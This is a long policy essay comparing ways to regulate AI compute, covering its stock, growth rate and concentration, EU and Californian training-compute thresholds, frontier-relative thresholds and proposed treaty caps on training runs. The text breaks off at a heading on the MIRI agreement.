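# Which measure of AI compute to regulate: its stock, its growth rate or its spread across developers

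## Three ways to measure compute for regulation

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). The word covers both the chips in a data centre and the operations those chips perform, and lawmakers now use it as a way to regulate advanced AI. Some laws require developers to report a model once its training exceeds a set number of operations. Draft treaties would ban training above a set size. Other proposals would slow the growth of compute, or limit how much of it one company or country may hold. These rules rely on different measures. A regulator can measure how much compute has accumulated, how fast that amount is growing, or how it is divided among developers and countries, and any one of these can change a lot while another stays the same.

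### Counting operations

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A total in FLOP differs from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.9×10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

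An outsider can estimate the compute used to train a language model from the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up the model) and the number of tokens (word fragments) it was trained on.

Training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The pass back through the model, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05×10¹¹) × (1.56×10¹³), or 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of training runs, lists the same figure.

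Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, gives 49 billion active parameters for the larger model, or roughly 2.9×10¹¹ FLOP per training token. The smaller model activates 13 billion, compared with 37 billion in the older DeepSeek-V3.2, so it uses almost two thirds less computation per token. Its base version still beats the older model on a wide range of benchmarks. Total training compute also depends on how many tokens each model was trained on.

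When a developer keeps its parameters and data secret, an outsider can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed reached in practice. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe this "hardware-based" approach alongside an "architecture-based" one, which uses the parameters and data.

### Why compute predicts capability, and why regulators like it

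As researchers train similar models with more compute, the error on the training task, such as guessing the next word, falls along a smooth curve that they can extend to larger runs. They call this pattern a scaling law. The curve depends on model size and the amount of data growing in the right proportion, so a shortage of good data could make its predictions wrong.

Lower error translates less smoothly into useful or dangerous abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until about 2×10²² FLOP, when performance jumped well above chance. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady progress. They may well be right about that progress, but this helps regulators little, since in many tasks only the right answer counts.

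Compute is also a poor guide to what specialised models can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) points out that AlphaFold 2 surpassed human performance at predicting protein structures with fewer than 10²³ operations. Because methods improve, a fixed number of operations also yields more capability each year.

Regulators accept these faults because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and so hard to control, while chips are physical goods. Heim and colleagues argue that governments can detect compute, since nobody can inconspicuously buy and run tens of thousands of advanced chips, and that they can also count it and withhold it from particular buyers. All of this is easier because a handful of companies, at some stages only one, dominate the supply chain. Heim and colleagues' post summarises a report by nineteen co-authors,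 several of them at OpenAI, and they warn that this might introduce bias. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, but can test what a model can do only once the model exists.

However, most of these advantages apply to chips much more than to a count of FLOP. Satellite images and building permits can show a large data centre, but not how many FLOP went into a finished model. For that, a regulator needs records from the developer or from the cloud company that rented out the machines. When Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores alone, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

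### One model, one developer, all the world's chips

Before comparing measures, it helps to separate three amounts that public debate tends to run together.

One way to measure compute is to count the computation used to train a single model. The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours and cost about $490 million, but cautions that its inputs come from xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

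Another measure is the compute one developer can use for experiments, training and inference (running finished models for users). Developers use different chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines the unit by a chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers, relative to the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two thirds of an H100. Because these are rated speeds, a fleet's H100e figure can overstate or understate the work it actually does. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025.

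The broadest measure of the amount of compute is the number of chips installed anywhere. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The 16 million figure assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. If they take six months, the figure falls to about 12 million.

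The three differ widely in scale. On paper, a fleet the size of OpenAI's could supply the 246 million chip-hours used to train Grok 4 in about six days, and all the world's running chips could do it in less than one. A limit on the size of a single run therefore leaves nearly all compute uncovered.

A developer's largest training run is also a poor guide to its total effort. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on the final training runs of released models with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The sample is small, the estimates have wide error bars, and shares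 measured in FLOP could differ from these shares of spending. Compute for final runs and total spending on research compute can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, in a period when OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion a year.

### Stock, growth rate and spread

A *stock measure* records an accumulated amount, such as the FLOP that went into a model or the chips installed at a given date. A *growth-rate measure* records how fast a stock rises, in per cent or orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year. A *spread measure* records how compute is distributed across developers, owners or countries.

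One common measure of spread is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each holder's percentage share, and ranges from near zero, when there are very many small holders, to 10,000, when there is only one.

Suppose four developers hold 60, 20, 10 and 10 units of compute, and a year later each holds 30. The stock has grown 20%, from 100 to 120. The largest holding has halved, and the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares, has dropped from 4,200 to 2,500. A cap of 110 units on the total would forbid this change, while a rule that no developer may hold more than 40% would require something like it. If the largest developer instead bought out the other three, the stock would stay at 100 and growth would be zero, but the index would rise to 10,000.

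In practice, too, the stock of compute has kept rising quickly even as growth slowed. The computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The installed stock still tripled in 2025.

The right measure depends on the concern behind the rule, and a rule that uses the wrong one can still look strict. A stock measure suits concerns about what a model above a certain size could do. The growth rate is a better fit if the concern is that institutions need time to adjust, and the spread matters if the concern is that a single company or state will pull ahead.

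The measures also differ in how much a regulator has to know. Measuring a growth rate takes two readings of the same stock, and their errors can compound. If the stock rose fivefold and each reading could be off by the factor of 2.2 mentioned above, the measured growth could be anywhere from almost none to 24-fold. A regulator with access to developers' records would measure growth far more accurately, but a growth rule depends on those records more than a rule on one model's size does.

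Spread needs a reading for every holder at once, and two prior decisions. The first is where the market ends. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates, for the end of 2025, of the compute in use at five leading developers:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
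| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10% |

The Herfindahl index for the five fleets alone is about 2,220, barely above the 2,000 that five equal fleets would give. When their shares are calculated from the 16 million H100e running worldwide, the same fleets contribute only about 325 points, and the worldwide index depends on how the remaining compute is divided among thousands of other users.

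The other decision is whether to assign compute to its owner or its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first by ownership, with around a quarter of the world total, and gives Chinese companies together just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI calculates that the five biggest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their joint share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. OpenAI probably uses slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, but the error ranges overlap so much that the order could be reversed.

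### The size and growth of the frontier

The frontier means the most capable models, or the largest training runs, at a given date. Several growth rates describe it, and they disagree:

| What grows | Factor per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | about 4 | 0.6 |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | about 3 | 0.5 |
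| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

All four come from Epoch AI's estimates. Training runs could grow faster than the supply of chips because developers used more chips at once and ran them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and one company's fleet can't keep growing faster than the world's, since a developer that keeps quadrupling its compute while the total triples must eventually run out of other people's chips to rent. A law that capped "the growth of compute" without specifying which quantity it meant would leave room for a dispute over a factor of two each year.

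Individual sites are growing quickly too. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e. By autumn 2026, the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had reached 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

There is little public data on the compute used to train the newest models. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP stops in mid-2025 and gives no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has no entry for the closed flagship models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Grok 4, released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run in September 2026. If the fivefold trend had continued from there, the largest run would now be around 4×10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody outside the companies can check this extrapolation.

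The hardware method at least shows how large a training run was possible. About 200,000 H100s, running for ninety days at 30% of their rated 8-bit speed, perform just under 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was more than eight times that size, so the leading developers could have done runs well beyond Grok 4's. They may not have done so, since GPT-5 had moved toward smaller runs.

### Filters and ceilings

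Regulators can use a threshold on any of these measures as a *filter* or a *ceiling*. A filter determines who must report, run tests or submit to examination, but doesn't prohibit anything. A ceiling is a limit that nobody may exceed.

A measure has to be more accurate if it sets a ceiling than if it serves as a filter. When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some tests and paperwork, and the regulator learns that the model is harmless. A ceiling would keep the same model from being built, so the regulator would never learn that it was harmless. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter for this reason. They regard compute as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for harm, and would use closer evaluation to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs. They accept precautions triggered by compute alone, provided that regulators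 can lift them later.

There is a case for capping compute rather than using it only to select models for testing. Heim and colleagues accept that limits in advance may be right where a harm would be too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards. Selecting models for testing also protects only as well as the tests do, so someone who doubts that evaluators can recognise a dangerous model has reason to prefer a ceiling despite its errors.

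But the counting method matters far more under a ceiling than under a filter. Developers fine-tune a model after its main training run, and some generate synthetic data for it beforehand, so a rule has to specify whether that work counts toward the total. Heim and Koessler would leave out fine-tuning, since it usually added around 1% to the main run's compute and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. They also thought the exact counting method was not critical, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year and a model near the threshold would soon have successors far above it. That argument is reasonable for a filter, but a ceiling gives developers a strong reason to stop just below it, so what they may build depends on how compute is counted.

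## Fixed training-compute thresholds in European and American law

The European Union and several American jurisdictions set a fixed amount of training compute above which a model's developer must report on it and manage its risks. The EU's AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶ operations, as did President Biden's executive order on AI, which he issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

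### Two thresholds in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for identifying them. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute. The test has exceptions, such as a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. The provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that puts it on the EU market, has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

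The duties become much heavier when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51 of the Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Systemic risk broadly means a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely and harm health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines it runs on.

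Notification can come before the model exists. Companies have to allocate chips well ahead of a large run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate falls below the threshold. They can use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 8×10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that used 1.04×10²⁵.

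A provider can contest the presumption by showing, for example through benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. It cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to manage. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The law therefore allows for the threshold capturing too many models or too few, but only developers above it have to notify the Commission, which must find the others itself.

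The Act's compute threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this level will rise over time. As training compute for the most advanced models rises further above this threshold, more providers will exceed it and still have a good case that their models don't belong in the category.

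These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that others went to more than thirty companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

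### What counts as training compute

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. One of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law) extends this to everything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable. The guidelines turn that into a working list:

| Counts toward the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, which is the main run on a large body of general data | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
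| Fine-tuning and any other training that changes the parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score a model's answers |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from |
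| | Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them all to select the ten. It counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This changes the model's parameters, so it counts too. The attempts take a lot of compute, and the Commission's examples don't mention them, but its general rule is to include all compute that contributes to capabilities, which seems to cover them.

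Whether a model crosses the EU threshold can depend on which compute is counted. Suppose a developer spends 8×10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, 1.5×10²⁴ on reinforcement learning and 10²⁴ on generating private synthetic data. The EU total is 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, which would put the model 20% below the threshold. They argue that scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so a threshold on the cumulative total has no empirical basis. They also think it impractical to remeasure compute after every fine-tuning.

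Their case rested partly on fine-tuning using little compute, and they made it in 2024, before reasoning models made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training. The Commission's broader count now looks like the better choice, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, often for very little computation. Such improvements add almost nothing to a FLOP count, even one that includes them.

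A larger gap is that the EU threshold doesn't count the compute used to train a parent model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a big one. If the parent took 5×10²⁵ FLOP to train and the student takes 4×10²⁴, including the compute used to generate private data from the parent, the student stays below the threshold even though it inherits much of the parent's capability. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than a set amount.

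### Models that other companies modify

The European Commission treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model poses systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for models with systemic risk.

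The Commission made this test relative because training a bigger model on the same extra data takes more compute. The test gives odd results for the largest models. Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, so another firm could use 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP to modify it, more than the threshold for an entirely new model, and still fall below the one-third line. If Meta did the same work, all of that compute would be added to the model's original total. The Commission concedes that few modifications meet the criterion today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Given how much capability post-training can add with little compute, a third is a high threshold, and a test of what the modified model can do would suit this problem better.

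None of these counting rules binds providers as the Act does. The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

### The American thresholds

The executive order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Heim and Koessler, companies had to tell the federal government about any such model they were developing or planning, report how they protected its weights (the trained parameters), and share red-teaming results. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. The order didn't specify which stages of training counted, and it left the Secretary of Commerce to define and update the technical conditions.

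California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those above a revenue limit must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also contain compute thresholds, and New York's is the same as California's.

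The Californian threshold is ten times the European one, so some models exceed only the European threshold. Llama 3.1-405B is well above the European threshold but well below the Californian one. Grok 4, at an estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP, is above both.

### Pressure to change the European number

The European procedure is quicker than the Californian one. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. It can do so by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted in the original law.

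The Commission has been under pressure to use this power since 2025. That July, independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models urged it to raise the threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). MLex also reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own firms, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six reports on regulating these models, covering training-compute thresholds among other subjects, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

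The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an internal note. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

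Heim and Koessler give reasons to lower the threshold as well as to raise it. Better algorithms allow developers to reach a dangerous level of capability with less compute, which argues for a lower threshold. The threshold might need to rise, however, if regulators learn that models just above it are harmless, or because cheaper computation brings in smaller firms that find the duties harder to bear. The same trend can lead someone worried about what models can do to want a lower threshold and someone worried about regulators' workload to want a higher one.

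### How many models will cross the thresholds

The best public forecast of that workload is Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, state of the art or historically important. They kept the 296 models released between 2017 and 2023, out of more than 450 with a compute estimate, and left out 2024 because new models take some months to reach the database.

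Kumar and Manning started from the total compute available for AI and worked down to individual models. They estimated growth in this total at 6.3-fold a year from historical data and at 3.4-fold from a separate forecast based on chips and data centres. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for a central estimate of 4.1-fold. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They assumed that each year's largest model used between 5% and 50% of this training compute.

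Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, total compute rose about tenfold with each tenfold increase in model size, so models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the compute. They assumed this pattern would continue, and drew models at random from each size band until the band's compute ran out. They repeated this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold at the end of the year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

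| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models added each year also rises. On the median forecast, 22 models cross 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. In the table, the median count above 10²⁶ at the end of 2028 is about the same as the count above 10²⁵ at the end of 2026. If the EU raised its threshold tenfold to match the American one, the AI Office would therefore reach that number of covered models roughly two years later.

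Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than they claim, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their median for 2024 was 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 24 in the database, but they had fixed the size of that year's largest model at its actual value. The intervals also don't account for the less prominent models missing from the database, an omission that Kumar and Manning acknowledge and that probably makes their medians too low. However, the world's installed AI compute tripled in 2025, and if the compute available for AI work keeps growing threefold a year rather than 4.1-fold, total compute in 2028 will be well below what the forecast assumes.

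The forecast can't be properly compared with today's count because Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold in the coming months. That fits the median forecast of 32 new ones in 2026, but "tens" would also fit many other forecasts. No model is publicly estimated to be above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a count of zero is within the forecast's range for 2026.

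The number of models a regulator has to deal with also differs from the number above a threshold. Kumar and Manning point out that European duties don't apply to models released only outside Europe, such as in China, and may not apply to some image and video generators. Companies that modify other firms' models could increase the number a regulator has to deal with.

### A threshold that moves with the largest run

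Kumar and Manning consider an alternative called a frontier-relative threshold, which covers any model within a set distance of the largest training run to date. In their example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months and applies the rules to each new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

This keeps the number of covered models nearly constant. The median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Covering only models trained with more than about a third of the largest run's compute would capture six to eight a year, and lowering the cutoff to about a thirtieth would capture 20 to 24. A regulator could plan its staffing more easily around these numbers than around a count that keeps rising.

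However, this stability comes partly from the method's assumptions. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute among model sizes in the same proportions relative to the largest run, and if they do, the number of models close to the largest run can hardly change. In the past that number has varied more. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Even the forecast for 2028 ranges from 7 to 35. A relative threshold should still prevent the steady rise in covered models that a fixed threshold produces, but the regulator's workload will vary from year to year.

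The more serious problem is that a model can drop out of coverage without changing. In 2024 the largest run in Kumar and Manning's data was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B, trained with about the same compute, was also at the frontier. A year later Grok 4 raised the record to around 5×10²⁶. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would then rise to 5×10²⁵ and no longer cover the Llama model, though anyone can still download it and use it as before. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, a record-setting model will fall below the threshold after about seventeen months.

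Under the relative rule, regulators could continue to supervise older models already on the register. A new model trained with the same amount of compute would still be exempt, even though it would probably be more capable because algorithms improve.

Whether a compute threshold should rise with the frontier depends on what the rule is for, as Kumar and Manning recognise. If the aim is to discover new dangers as soon as they appear, it makes sense to concentrate on the largest models and raise the threshold once tests have shown that a given size is safe. But if a model can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after rivals have trained something ten times larger. A relative threshold could be justified in that case only if society's defences improved as fast as the frontier moved, which a count of FLOP does not measure.

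A relative threshold also requires more information than a fixed one, because the regulator has to know the size of the largest training run anywhere. A company can compare its own model with 10²⁵ FLOP without knowing anything about its competitors. Under a relative threshold, an unusually large run by one developer would also reduce everyone else's duties. I don't think these problems are a reason to reject the idea, but they are a reason to use it alongside a fixed threshold rather than as a replacement.

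### Is a crude filter good enough?

Some critics would abandon compute thresholds altogether. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued for this in spring 2024 in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional. He contrasts the thresholds with American banking law, which regulates banks more strictly as their capital grows. Banks want to grow anyway, so lighter rules give them limited reason to stay small. But compute is a cost that AI companies already want to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

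Ball's examples of cheaper development vary in strength. He cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one eighteenth of the parameters, but a small model can still take a lot of compute if it is trained on a lot of data. He also describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI merged existing open models into a better one with almost no new training. The EU's later method of counting compute partly addresses this, since it includes the compute used to train the original models. His general point about falling costs is harder to answer. As costs fall, a fixed threshold that only the largest companies can reach today will cover ordinary firms in a few years.

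Ball therefore sees problems both with raising the threshold and with leaving it fixed. If regulators keep raising it to follow the frontier, they supervise only the largest companies, which in his view already test their models seriously, while smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities below the threshold. With a fixed threshold, they eventually supervise much of the industry. Ball would accept reporting at frontier levels of compute, but would otherwise rely on existing law, voluntary technical standards and better testing practices.

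Heim and Koessler reply that falling costs don't amount to evasion. With a given method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold also gets a weaker model, and methods improve gradually enough for regulators to adjust. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, adds that the obvious alternative, regulating by dangerous capabilities alone, would be worse because every developer would have to run expensive tests on every model, and start-ups would suffer most. With a compute threshold, only the few models above it need testing, and if those prove safe, regulators can raise the threshold.

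This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but a poor one to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because a model below the threshold never reaches the tests. The essay in Transformer relied on the observation that the leading language models had always been those with the most training compute. That is no longer safe to assume, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The essay also set aside how to handle dangerous capabilities once they spread to smaller models, where Ball's argument is strongest.

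Compute thresholds can still be defended on narrower grounds, as an easy way to find the developers most likely to produce something new and dangerous, provided that regulators can also act on models below the threshold. The AI Act provides this power through designation. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. Neither test results nor user numbers are available early enough to replace compute as the initial filter.

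### Compute spent when a model is used

Reasoning models create a further difficulty because they generate a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and on hard problems more steps often produce better answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this approach prominent. The essay in Transformer acknowledged that training compute might therefore become a less reliable guide to capability.

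A count of training compute excludes the computation a model does while answering, because that computation doesn't change the model's parameters. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so generating one token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP, excluding the extra compute needed for long texts. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes 5×10¹³ FLOP. If the model first works through 50,000 tokens, the compute rises a hundredfold and the answer may be much better, but the training compute is the same. A service that generated 100 trillion tokens with this model would use 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the European threshold, but none of it would count toward the model's training compute.

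Under the European Commission's rules, the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts toward the training total. A page of reasoning therefore adds to a model's training compute if the developer trains on it, but not if a customer only reads it. This is consistent as a count of training compute but less satisfactory as a guide to risk, since the customer may be getting help that the model could not have given with less compute.

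The essay in Transformer proposes counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference. The EU and California already count reinforcement learning. Inference is much harder to include because it depends on what users ask after release, which the developer can't know in advance. The essay also mentions a rule from drafts of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, that would cover any model with capabilities similar to those of a model above the threshold. This would reach a small model that performs well when it uses a lot of inference compute, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether it qualifies, and the threshold was meant to spare developers such tests.

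Regulators could instead set thresholds for hardware. The executive order also required companies to report computing clusters above a certain capacity, and Heim and Koessler point out that such clusters can run models as well as train them. A rule of this kind covers the hardware used for inference, but the regulator doesn't learn from it which models are running on that hardware or what they can do.

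## A fixed ceiling on training runs: the treaty proposals

The compute thresholds in European and American law impose extra duties on some developers but don't stop anyone from training a model. Several draft treaties would use the same measure, the number of operations, to limit the size of training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of such proposals, found that most set a threshold on training compute and regulate whatever exceeds it. Of the three proposals below, two would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and the third would set the limit a thousand times higher than those two.

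### Two ceilings for two purposes

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Miotti wrote while at the AI company Conjecture, contains a complete draft treaty. States would prohibit any system, civilian or military, trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could go ahead after showing that it followed suitable safeguards, such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous capabilities.

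Miotti's prohibition covers training, deploying, transferring, possessing and using a system above the ceiling. The general obligations make no exception for existing models. Training Llama 3.1-405B took about 38 times the compute the ceiling allows, so everyone who has downloaded it would have to delete it. The treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, and the definition has no rule for converting the 8-bit or 16-bit operations that developers now often use in training.

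The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a different limit because he has a different purpose. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes capping the total compute used to produce any output of a model at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which a model may run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would report to a regulator once they reached 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

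Aguirre wants the caps to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He accepts that limits this high probably wouldn't prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches human abilities. For AGI he relies mainly on liability and safety regulation. Developers of systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality would be liable for harm even without proof of fault. Training Grok 4 took about half the compute that Aguirre would allow. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, they already use about four times his limit.

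The cap on speed would also limit inference, which a count of training compute leaves out. The cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is roughly the combined rated 8-bit speed of 50,000 H100s. A system the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so it could generate about a billion tokens a second before it reached the cap. No single chain of reasoning needs that much, but a company with many customers might, so the rule's effect depends on whether thousands of copies of a model count as one system. Aguirre describes a system as connected neural networks and other software, which suggests that copies working together would count as one system, while copies answering unrelated customers would not.

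### The MIRI agreement

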